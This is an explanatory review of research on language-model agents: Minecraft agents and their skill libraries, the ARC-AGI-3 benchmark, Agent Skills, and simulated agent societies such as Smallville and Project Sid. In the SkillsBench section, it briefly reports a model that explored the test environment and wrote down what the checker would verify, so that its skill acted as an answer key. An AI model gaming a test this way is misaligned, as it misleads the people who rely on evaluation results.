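ADAM learns recipes by experiment. Its scaffold replaces action names with letters, so GPT-4 cannot guess what an action does from a name like `gatherWoodLog`. The scaffold runs an action several times with every known item in the inventory and records which items disappear and which appear. GPT-4 then proposes which items the action requires, and the scaffold removes them one at a time to check whether the action still works. If GPT-4 proposes that planks require logs and a crafting table, the action still works without the table, so the scaffold drops the table from the recipe.

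The comparison was unfair to Voyager. Yu and Lu did not change Voyager's error messages, so GPT-4 could get a message to collect ingredients for a recipe that no longer applied. An agent that relied on its feedback would do much worse because of this, however good it was at learning. ADAM could also start its experiments with chosen items, while Voyager had to gather its own. Voyager's failure in this world is therefore weaker evidence for the rival account than the results from Mars, which did not have these obstacles.

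In *ADAM*, where the scaffold ran the experiments, GPT-4 helped to find the correct requirements for all 35 actions tested, in both the original game and the altered one. A smaller model, Llama 2 13B, managed five in the original game and none in the altered one, even though Yu and Lu had trained it on Minecraft recipes. So GPT-4 could work out unfamiliar rules if a scaffold arranged the right evidence. Voyager's loop instead prompted GPT-4 to fix failed programs, and seldom gave it a reason to doubt the recipes behind them.

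Later designers tried to build such doubt into the agent. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), whose agent also played in Mars, checks each proposed action against a model of that particular world's rules before the agent takes it.

### Games no model can have read about

An altered Minecraft still has trees, pickaxes and ore, and most of what a language model knows about them remains true. To test learning without this knowledge, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI reasoning contests, set up a small studio to invent games from scratch, which it described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

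Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and avoided conventions such as green for go. They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

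Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. An agent's score on each level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human took and a is the number the agent took. The score is capped for agents that use fewer actions than the human. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

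When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The squared penalty makes the score lower than a plain success rate would be, but it doesn't fully explain a score this low. The foundation stopped an agent after five times the usual human number of actions, and finishing a level just before that point would still earn about 4%. An average of 0.5% therefore means the models left most levels unfinished.

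Agents built on leading language models had done no better on an early version of the games. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) wrote a program that mapped the screens it had reached and tried untested actions in a sensible order. The program learned nothing, but it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than those agents did.

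This strongly supported the rival account. Models far more capable than GPT-4 could do very little in a game they knew nothing about. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded more generally that AI reasoning was tied to knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning was not.

The scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the 55 games that the foundation reserves for testing commercial models. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

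| Date (2026) | Model | Standard scaffold | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. So by late 2026, agents could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, at least when the game was small and turn-based.

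Part of the improvement came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning between moves. Even a clever model can't learn much if it has to rediscover the rules every few turns. But preserved reasoning doesn't explain the whole rise, because scores on the standard scaffold also rose from 0.5% to 81.2%.

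Unlike Voyager, several of the successful agents wrote down how the game worked. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra expressing each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold around the same idea in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules as a program, checks whether the program reproduces everything seen so far, and uses it to plan its moves. On the benchmark's easier public games, the scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's weights.

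The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) comes closer to Voyager. It keeps files of reusable scripts, much like Voyager's skills, and lists the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Those lists hold the kind of information that Tang and colleagues found missing from a library of successes. The agent scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card, and nobody had trained the model on the test games.

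A scaffold can also contain its human designers' knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a scaffold that researchers had developed on some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The scaffold had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. Voyager's hand-written control functions and its instruction to upgrade tools also contain human knowledge, so its designers deserve some of the credit along with GPT-4 and the loop.

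Training may also have contributed to the recent scores. A developer can generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed that Gemini 3, given a grid of bare numbers, used the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. A model with this practice would still have to find the rules of each new game, but it could predict fairly well what sort of rules they would be.

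The scores of late 2026 show that a language-model agent can do more than recite and can learn a world it has never read about. They don't change the verdict on the 2023 agent, because GPT-4 in Voyager never faced that test, and on the evidence from Mars it would have done badly. The ARC games are also narrower than Minecraft in one respect, since each has a fixed, though hidden, goal and a person can finish it in about 20 minutes, so an agent never has to decide what is worth learning next.

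### Do people not do the same?

Defenders of Voyager can reply that nobody starts a new game without prior knowledge. A person new to Minecraft already expects wood to come from trees and iron to be better than stone, and many beginners look up recipes before their first night in the game. If what GPT-4 has read counts against it, then what most human players have read should count against them too.

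The design of the ARC games supports part of this reply. The foundation allowed for some prior knowledge. It assumed that any player, human or machine, would expect objects to persist and collide, understand inside and outside, have a rough sense of gravity and bouncing, and recognise that some things on the screen pursue goals. Cognitive scientists call this core knowledge. A test that excluded it would be unfair to people as well, and it's hard to see what such a test would measure.

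But GPT-4's advantage in Minecraft was more specific. A player can go into any game expecting harder materials to make better tools, and then test that assumption. GPT-4 already knew Minecraft's actual recipes, such as that three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe. Using those recipes well takes real skill, but Voyager's success with them doesn't show whether it could have discovered them itself.

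The reply supports the claim that Voyager was competent, but not that it made discoveries, because nearly everything it found was in GPT-4's training data. Voyager turned patchy knowledge into working programs far better than AutoGPT could with the same model, and people deserve credit when they do that.

People also differ from Voyager in how they respond when their knowledge turns out to be wrong. Tang and colleagues give the example of an American driver in Britain, who finds the traffic strange at first but soon adapts to driving on the left. A player who tried to make a copper sword in 2023 would have found that the game didn't have one and remembered that. Voyager added the task to a list of failures that didn't record why the attempt had failed, and GPT-4 could propose it again.

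## Do growing skill libraries make agents better over time?

Wang and colleagues wrote that Voyager's skills compound. If so, an agent should keep reusing its old programs in new tasks, and its lead over an agent that stores nothing should widen as its library grows. Their 2023 ablation didn't settle whether this happens, because the runs were short and the library mostly saved time. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a much longer experiment with OpenKAGE, a system in which several Minecraft agents pool what they learn.

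### What OpenKAGE agents keep and share

An OpenKAGE group has three agents, each with its own written personality. They play in separate copies of the same Minecraft world, so they never meet. Each morning an agent sets a goal, then writes one short JavaScript program after another until the day ends. At the next dawn, the game pauses while the model rereads the day's events and selects what to keep.

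Agents keep some notes private, such as where their camp is or how they died on a certain day, and share the rest with the group. Under the model's instructions, a note goes to the group if somebody who did not live through that day could use it as it stands. For example, one agent's private memory describes watering a farm, washing away a wheat plant and replanting it. The matching group note explains which Mineflayer function pours a bucket and that a separate lower pit stops the flooding.

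Every second night, the model merges the three agents' notes into a shared graph, in which links such as "requires" connect the notes. It combines different wordings of the same lesson and marks lessons that several agents reached independently. When two notes conflict, it assesses whether each is true under different conditions, such as day and night.

When an agent sets a goal, the scaffold finds the notes closest in meaning to the goal and follows links outward from them. It chooses links at random, weighting each by e^z × s. Here z is the link's relevance to the goal compared with the other links from the same note, and s starts at 1 and rises a little whenever a search returns the note the link leads to. A note can therefore become easier to find because agents have found it before, whether or not it helped them.

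OpenKAGE handles programs differently because rewording code can break it. The other agents get each program exactly as its author wrote it, and only the author may change or withdraw it. From the next morning, every agent can call any program in the group's library, though each agent's prompt lists only the 20 with the best records and a few that match its current goal. The model also has instructions to write functions that accept different inputs, which should prevent near-duplicates like Voyager's `mineTenCobblestone` and `mineEightCobblestone`.

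### Thirty days in Minecraft

In their main comparison, Yuan and colleagues ran each method ten times for 30 game days, with three agents per run and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model. They also ran OpenKAGE and the planner-only agent on three other models. All runs used the same world at the hard setting. Agents kept their items when they died, and game time stopped while the model generated a response.

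Besides the planner-only agent, the researchers re-implemented Voyager and a newer system called Echo. According to *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game* (2026), Echo sorts what it has learned into five kinds of knowledge, such as an item's structure and function, and looks for patterns that carry over to new tasks. In its original tests, Echo unlocked items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, often several similar ones in quick succession.

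The table counts how many of each method's 30 agents on DeepSeek reached a milestone.

| Method | Deaths per agent | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager (re-implemented) | 228.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo (re-implemented) | 73.6 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner-only | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

OpenKAGE's lead is clearest at the end of the route, in obtaining obsidian and entering the Nether. The six agents that obtained obsidian came from four of OpenKAGE's ten runs. If four successes had been spread at random across these ten runs and the ten planner-only runs, all four would have been OpenKAGE's about 4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is even less likely given that OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian with all four backbone models that Yuan and colleagues tried, while none of the 120 planner-only agents did.

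Diamond tools are a different story.

| Backbone | Diamond tools, planner-only | Diamond tools, OpenKAGE | Deaths, planner-only | Deaths, OpenKAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27.9 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| hy4-preview | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 64.9 | 42.1 |

The planner-only agent, which has no memory, did better on two models, and far better on hy4-preview. Across all four models, 81 planner-only agents made diamond tools, compared with 75 OpenKAGE agents. Stored knowledge reduced deaths everywhere, so it may have made some agents too cautious to look for diamonds.

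Yuan and colleagues argue that their agents didn't survive by exploring less. Their evidence is that the agents earned more of the game's experience points per life on three of the four models. But that measure divides an agent's points by its deaths plus one, so an agent that dies less often scores higher even if it earns no more points. The measure therefore can't rule out that the agents survived by exploring less.

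### How far this Voyager differed from the original

The Voyager that died 229 times per agent, or nearly eight times a game day, was a modified version of the program that Wang and colleagues released. Yuan and colleagues kept its curriculum, coding loop, self-verification and skill library. They removed the control functions that people had written for it, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and made every method work from Mineflayer's own calls, because they wanted to measure whether agents could build such routines for themselves.

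They also replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek, removed the optional wiki questions and answers, and changed the overall goal to surviving, exploring and building. Without the control functions, the agent could repeatedly fail Voyager's preset first task, so they let the curriculum take over after five failures in a row.

The figure of 1 in 30 therefore doesn't measure the original Voyager's performance, and Yuan and colleagues don't claim it does. The original made iron tools in every run, within 160 prompting iterations. The new version ran about 2,000 programs per agent, and 29 of its 30 agents got no further than iron. Some of that difference is probably due to the removal of the hand-written functions, which had provided abilities and also posted the messages about missing ingredients that GPT-4 used to correct its code.

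Yet the planner-only agent, which also had no control functions and stored nothing, still made diamond tools in 16 cases. One advantage was that its prompt contained everything it had tried that day, whereas Voyager's design starts each call from a fresh prompt. Scaffolds in 2023 had to work around models' short memory, but by 2026 a model could reread a whole day of its own attempts, and on this evidence that helped more than Voyager's library.

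Echo succeeded with the same software for writing and checking code that Voyager used, so Voyager's problems probably came from how it chose tasks or reused what it had learned. But Yuan and colleagues had given Echo a rule that each new task must go beyond its last success, because otherwise it kept swapping one material for another of the same tier. That rule pushes an agent up the tech tree and may account for some of Echo's 26 successes.

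About 88% of Voyager's deaths had the same cause as an earlier death and happened within 16 blocks of it, compared with 45% for OpenKAGE. Voyager's scaffold kept a list of failed tasks but did not record what had killed the agent.

### Did the agents use one another's programs?

OpenKAGE agents often used programs that other agents had written. By day 30, an agent on DeepSeek could call about 132 programs, about 44 of which it had written itself. On every backbone model, between 62% and 65% of calls went to another agent's program. For example, an agent named Carol wrote `staircaseClimbToSurface` on the second day. All three agents in the group were using it from the third day, and by the end the other two had called it 81 times.

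Borrowed programs also ran without errors about as often as an agent's own. On DeepSeek, 5.6% of calls to teammates' programs ended in an error, compared with 6.9% of calls to the agent's own. These rates only measure whether the code ran to the end, so a program that finished without finding any iron would not count as an error.

The ten DeepSeek groups wrote around 1,300 programs in total but called only 462 of them, so roughly two-thirds seem never to have run again. The agents made about one library call for every five programs they wrote.

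The library also grew much faster than the agents' ability to stay alive. It nearly tripled from day 10 to day 30, but deaths per day stayed roughly flat for agents running on DeepSeek, rose on GLM-5.3, and fell only on the other two models. A flat death rate may hide some improvement, because agents that are doing well spend later days in more dangerous places, near lava and deep underground, but if skills were compounding, we would expect deaths to fall.

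Yuan and colleagues tested the components by removing or changing them one at a time, again with ten runs each on DeepSeek.

| Version | Deaths per agent | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| No sharing between agents | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared notes left unmerged | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Search returns notes without their links | 15.6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
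| No private memories | 11.6 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| No group notes and no programs | 14.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner-only | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

None of these versions removes only the programs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the skill library's contribution. Agents with neither programs nor group notes died about half as often as the planner-only agent, so private memories alone improved survival. They made fewer diamond tools than the full system, but the missing notes could explain that as easily as the missing programs.

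Results from the version with unmerged notes suggest that the notes mattered a good deal. Its agents borrowed programs about as often as before, with the same success rate, but only 14 of them made diamond tools. Two had the full procedure for making obsidian in their notes, along with matching programs, but failed for days to carry it out. Yuan and colleagues suspect that having many similar incident reports left the agents knowing what had happened but not what to do next. They also warn that results vary so much between runs that ten runs per version are too few to show which component the gains depend on.

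### Giving the knowledge to a new group

If a skill library holds real knowledge, new agents should benefit from it. Yuan and colleagues took the shared graph and programs from one finished DeepSeek run and gave them to new agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model. In three runs, seven of the nine agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without the graph and programs. Deaths fell from 25.7 to 19.7 per agent, and one agent obtained obsidian.

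This resembles the 2023 test in which AutoGPT improved after receiving Voyager's library, and it suggests that stored knowledge doesn't depend on the model that produced it. But the new agents played in the same world as the old ones. The model was told to leave coordinates out of shared notes, but nobody checked that it always did, and a note giving the position of a diamond would have worked just as well for the new group. Testing the new agents in a second world would have settled whether the notes helped because they contained general knowledge or because they contained locations.

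### Mathematical libraries that went unused

OpenKAGE's gains also required more computing. It processed about 4.2 times as much text as the planner-only agent and took 1.6 times as long to run. Extra computing doesn't guarantee progress, since Voyager and Echo called the model far more often than OpenKAGE did and made less progress. Still, nobody tested how the planner-only agent would perform with as much computing as OpenKAGE used.

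Researchers have made that comparison in mathematics, and the results counted against skill libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems whose designers had reported better results from building a library. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven results that later proofs can use. TroVE answers maths questions by writing Python and stores useful functions.

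LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two different solutions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, it ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them, a perfect-square test and a primality test, a total of three times in correct answers.

Researchers then measured how LEGO-Prover and TroVE performed without reuse. Without sharing lemmas between problems, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem on a set of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four areas of mathematics tested.

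An agent can benefit from a stored program by adapting it, even without calling it directly, and *LEGO-Prover* claimed this benefit too. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by calculating how much of a lemma would have to be deleted or replaced before it appeared inside a proof. Lemmas in the prompt did influence the proof being written, but their influence across two or more proofs was no more detectable than that of lemmas the model had never been shown.

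The improvement came from extra computation. Each attempt by LEGO-Prover used about six times as much computation as one by the simpler method it had beaten, or 14 times as much with a reasoning model. With equal computation, the simpler method did as well or better. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found the same for TroVE. Its designers had reported 20% of answers correct, against 12% for a model with no library. Given as many attempts as TroVE, the model with no library scored 24%. TroVE reached 25% after Sesterhenn and colleagues fixed a mistake in its code, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

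A skill library seems to help most when the same job keeps coming up and nobody has already written a tool for it. This may explain why the Minecraft agents reused their skills far more than the mathematical ones did. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the maths questions were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered whatever they had in common. Minecraft tasks are more repetitive, since almost every plan involves digging, climbing out of a hole or surviving the night. Yuan and colleagues had also deliberately removed the ready-made functions for mining and crafting, so some of the skills their agents built replaced functions that Voyager's designers had supplied.

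### Agent Skills and who writes them

Many office jobs fit that description, and AI companies now sell something that looks a lot like a skill library. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version in October, and two months later the company published the format as an open standard for other companies' agents.

A skill in this sense is a folder that must contain a file of written instructions and may also contain programs and reference material. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each installed skill in its prompt. If a skill looks relevant, the agent reads its instructions and opens the other files only when needed. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms, which includes a program that lists a form's fields. Claude, Anthropic's model, can run the program without loading either the program or the form into its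 prompt.

Like Voyager, Agent Skills keep knowledge outside the model, find it by its description and let people read or edit it. But Voyager wrote its own programs, while Agent Skills come mainly from people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Skills for Claude helps AI agents perform certain tasks better* (2025) reported that the launch included ready-made skills for tasks such as making Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations, and that users could write their own. Anthropic compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. It suggests asking Claude to write down what worked and what went wrong during a task, with a person supervising. Anthropic hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

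People took up the format quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills in the spring of 2026. Of those they could download, 60% were a single file of instructions. This collection is mostly prose, unlike Voyager's library, which was all code. The average skill scored 6.2 on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity and similar qualities.

### Skills written by people and by models

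Li and colleagues also tested whether skills help agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and a program checks each answer. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, with and without skills that people had written or selected. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

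The skills helped most on tasks that depended on procedures the models didn't know well. When asked to identify flooding at river stations without a skill, the agents made up their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with a skill that specified the method the US Geological Survey uses. Average gains were 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics, where the models already knew more.

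Most users should expect worse results than these, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because they led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less, about 10 points compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer.

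On three of the combinations, they also had the model write the skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. In this experiment, one session of the model read the task and wrote a skill for it, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session then used the skill. The models were therefore writing down what they expected to work. Voyager stored a program only after it had worked, so the experiment did not test the idea that began with Voyager.

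Some of the skills stated errors as fact. In a task about a 3D scan, the model wrote that the measurements were in millimetres, and relying on this in the next session produced a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The checking program rejected that reading at the time, but Li and colleagues later changed it to accept both. In one of the rare successes, the model had explored the test environment and written down what would be checked, so the skill was closer to an answer key than to a general method.

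The fall below the no-skills score is harder to explain. Li and colleagues read 12 attempts in detail, and in 10 of them the agent had never opened the skills, so their contents couldn't have misled it. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task, but that doesn't explain the results of the other two agents, which wrote their skills beforehand. The safest conclusion is that models were much worse than people at writing skills in advance. All three models are older than the ones that nearly completed the ARC games, so the gap may have narrowed since.

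*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer picture of what agents can learn from practice. It moves Voyager's method from games to SUMO, a program that engineers use to simulate road traffic. One agent proposes tasks that would fill gaps in what the system can do, another attempts them, and a third checks the results. In about 80 hours, the system produced 150 skills and 153 pages of notes. This material didn't help every model, and it didn't always make the work cheaper, but it raised success by up to 25 percentage points on two sets of 40 tasks that the system had not practised.

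### Repairing and retiring skills

Voyager's loop had no step for revisiting stored programs, so the fault in `craftWoodenPlanks`, which failed whenever the agent started without a log, could stay in the library indefinitely. Such faults accumulate as a library grows, and in a shared library they affect every agent. Much of the 2026 work on skills has been about maintaining stored skills.

OpenKAGE counts each program's successes and failures across the whole group. Every night, the program's author sees these counts with sample error messages and can rewrite or withdraw the program. On DeepSeek, authors made 232 revisions to 160 programs and withdrew programs 50 times. One function for placing blocks had failed because the block had nothing underneath to support it. Its author added a check, and the next 14 calls all succeeded.

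For the 151 revisions after which agents used the program again, the failure rate fell from 31.3% of calls to 7.3%. Yuan and colleagues point out that this overstates the benefit. Most revisions were to programs that had just failed, and a program chosen after an unusually bad run will usually fail less often afterward even if it isn't changed. In 29 cases the revised program failed more often than before. Since the counts record only errors, the method also can't detect a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

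Liu and colleagues' SimSkill goes further in some ways. It merges overlapping skills and checks the collection for problems after each round of learning. It also keeps complete records of failed attempts, which Voyager's library did not keep. Tang and colleagues had found that agents need these records when the rules change. Liu and colleagues also describe SkillOpt, another 2026 system, which accepts a change to a skill only if it improves results on tasks not used in the revision. This test is stricter than counting errors, but it needs a supply of tasks whose answers a program can check.

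There is no reliable ranking of these methods yet. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which proposes one of them, uses the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. An earlier method, SkillRevise, was tested on a set that included only 79 of those tasks, and some of the 79 changed between the two tests, so the scores can't be compared directly. Newer tests may be more informative. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, lists one called SkillCraft, in which agents work through 126 long tasks and save sequences of actions that succeed. This is close to what Voyager did, except that researchers, not the agent, choose the tasks.

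## What did the simulated civilizations show?

OpenKAGE's agents shared notes and programs but never met. In an agent society, many agents live in one world, where they can talk, trade and influence one another. Researchers hoped that such groups would develop a division of labour, laws and a culture, which no single agent could do alone.

### A party in Smallville

The best-known early agent society was set in Smallville, a small town in the style of the game The Sims, rather than in Minecraft. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 agents in the town and ran it on ChatGPT for two game days. Each agent started with one paragraph about its job and relationships. The scaffold recorded everything the agent saw and did, and chose which memories to put in the prompt by how recent, important and relevant they were. Now and then the model drew broader conclusions from these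 memories, a step called reflection, and used them when planning the agent's day.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party at a café, and another, Sam, the intention of running for mayor. Two days later, 12 other agents had heard about the party and seven about the candidacy. Five of the 12 came to the party. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of a possible 300.

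The researchers traced each agent's knowledge of the news to a conversation, so none of them had made it up. But agents also embellished. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which Sam had never mentioned. Another agent said a neighbour called Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the Smallville simulation semi-autonomous because people supplied the ideas that started it. This mattered little for the original goal of making believable characters. When 100 people ranked the agents' answers to interview questions, they preferred the full scaffold to versions without reflection or planning, and to answers that humans had written in character. But the agents did not have to achieve anything to be believable, and Smallville was not a survival game.

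### How one agent's mistake misleads the others

In a post introducing the project, Altera wrote that its mission was to build "digital humans", and that this required building societies for them. Its founder, the neuroscientist Robert Yang, closed his laboratory at MIT in December 2023 to focus on the company, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*.

*Project Sid* explains why groups of agents tended to get stuck. Suppose someone asks an agent what it is eating, and the model answers "a bagel" because that is a plausible reply, even though the agent has no bagel. The false answer goes into the agent's memory and then into its next prompt, so the agent acts as if it has eaten and stops looking for food.

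In a group, the mistake can spread. In Altera's example, an agent called Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby agrees but goes exploring instead, because separate model calls handle Abby's speech and actions. Bob now plans to mine with a pickaxe that doesn't exist, and may tell others about it. In its post, Altera described the same problem in a chain of command, where a queen passed tasks to managers, who passed them to workers. One miscommunication could lead the whole group further and further from what the queen had asked for.

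Altera's solution was a scaffold called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), which runs ten modules at once and at different speeds. Small, fast neural networks handle reflexes, so an agent can react to a threat while a language model is still generating the agent's plans. Other modules store memories, set goals, judge what other agents want, produce speech and carry out actions. All the modules read and update a shared record of the agent's state.

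Running modules in parallel would make Abby's problem worse if each of them could decide what to do. PIANO therefore gives the main decisions to one module, the cognitive controller:

1. The scaffold reduces the shared record to a summary of what matters at that moment.
2. The controller sees only the summary and makes one high-level decision, such as giving Bob a pickaxe.
3. The scaffold sends this decision to the other modules. The speech module talks in line with it, and the skill module turns it into game actions.

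The summary helps the controller focus on relevant information. It also lets designers decide what the controller always receives. To make an agent sociable, for example, they can always include information about other agents.

A simpler remedy would be for one model call to produce both the speech and the action. Altera rejected this because it would not work for an agent that also had to control its gaze, face and limbs. Minecraft characters need little such control, so a single call might have been enough for these experiments.

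Altera never tested its agents without the controller. Even the stripped-down agent it used for comparison kept the controller, along with memory and skill execution, and Altera didn't measure how often an agent's words and actions disagreed. The Transmitter's column may be right that words mean something to these agents because the words refer to things in their world, so two agents talking about a pickaxe both know what it is. But knowing what a pickaxe was didn't make Bob's actions match his words.

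### What single agents collected

PIANO also has an action-awareness module, which addresses errors like the imaginary bagel by comparing what the agent expected an action to do with what actually happened. Altera tested the module by placing 25 agents too far apart to meet, giving them no items, and instructing them to explore and gather. After 30 minutes, agents with the full scaffold had found an average of 17 different items, and agents without action awareness had found fewer.

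Some agents found fewer than five items, while the best found 30 to 40. The difference was mostly due to where they started, since some began in rich forests and others in caves. Altera considered the best results comparable to those of a person with some Minecraft experience.

In a longer test, 49 agents played for four hours and together found about 320 items, a third of everything in the game. The total then levelled off, at about the same point in repeated runs. In its launch video, as Slashdot reported, Altera said this was five times more than anyone had reported for an individual agent. That ratio is consistent with Voyager's 63 items, but it compares the combined total of 49 agents with the total for one. Altera's best individual agents found just over 70 items.

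*Project Sid* is more careful than the video and warns against a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues measured Voyager's progress in prompting iterations, not minutes. Voyager also kept its items when it died and received information about more of the surrounding blocks, so Altera's agents may have been better than the small difference suggests. Their performance also depended heavily on the underlying model, GPT-4o, and the same scaffold did not get as far with older models.

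Altera ran the 49 agents under the same conditions as the 25 that could not meet, so reaching the total did not require a society. The total mostly shows how much a large number of agents can find by exploring separately.

### Friends and professions

Altera then tested whether agents could judge how others felt about them. In a small experiment, a chef with limited food had to feed four hungry characters who liked the chef to different degrees. The chef gave the most food to the characters it believed valued it.

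In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities spent four hours, or 12 game days, in one world. A language model scored how likeable each agent sounded from its description, and how much the other agents seemed to like it from their notes. Among agents that at least five others had got to know, the correlation between the two scores was 0.81. Without the modules for social awareness it was 0.62, so those agents could still tell pleasant characters from unpleasant ones, but their opinions were more neutral. For each extra point of likeability, an agent's liking score rose by 0.37 points with the modules and by 0.16 without them.

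In the experiment on professions, 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in the same village. Their shared goal was to survive together and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the model reassessed each agent's subgoal based on what the other agents were doing. Afterwards, GPT-4o processed the subgoals in groups of five and assigned each agent a job title.

The agents divided into farmers, miners, guards, engineers, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. Altera measured the variety with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents in role i. Entropy is zero if every agent has the same role and highest if the agents are spread evenly across roles. It fell when Altera removed the social-awareness module, because agents then chose similar roles and kept changing them. Scouts and strategists appeared when the shared goal was a military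 society, and curators and collectors appeared when it was an artistic village.

Agents with different roles also acted differently. Farmers gathered seeds, artists picked flowers and guards made fences. This is reasonable evidence that agents who can see what others are doing will divide the work.

But Altera had supplied much of the work that the agents divided among themselves. The agents began with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which is almost a list of jobs. Altera also instructed them in the prompt to keep a subgoal until they had accomplished it, so their roles lasted partly because they were following instructions. It banned building as well, because the agents couldn't see and so were bad at it. Some of the job titles also overstated the work. One "engineer" had the subgoal of improving the farm, and Altera conceded that "farmer"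 would have been just as accurate.

*Project Sid* gives no figures on whether the village became more efficient. Its agents also worked for only twenty minutes, which was too short to show whether they get better at a job by staying in it. Such improvement is a large part of why specialisation helps people.

### A vote on taxes

The tax experiment had better controls. Each 20-minute run had 25 villagers who paid tax and voted, three influencers, and an election manager who stayed outside the village. The constitution set the tax at 20%. Every two minutes, the villagers received a signal and had 20 seconds to put part of their belongings into community chests.

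Five minutes into the run, villagers and influencers gave their opinions on the constitution. The election manager turned these into amendments, the villagers voted, and everyone received the new constitution at the ten-minute mark. Five more tax collections followed.

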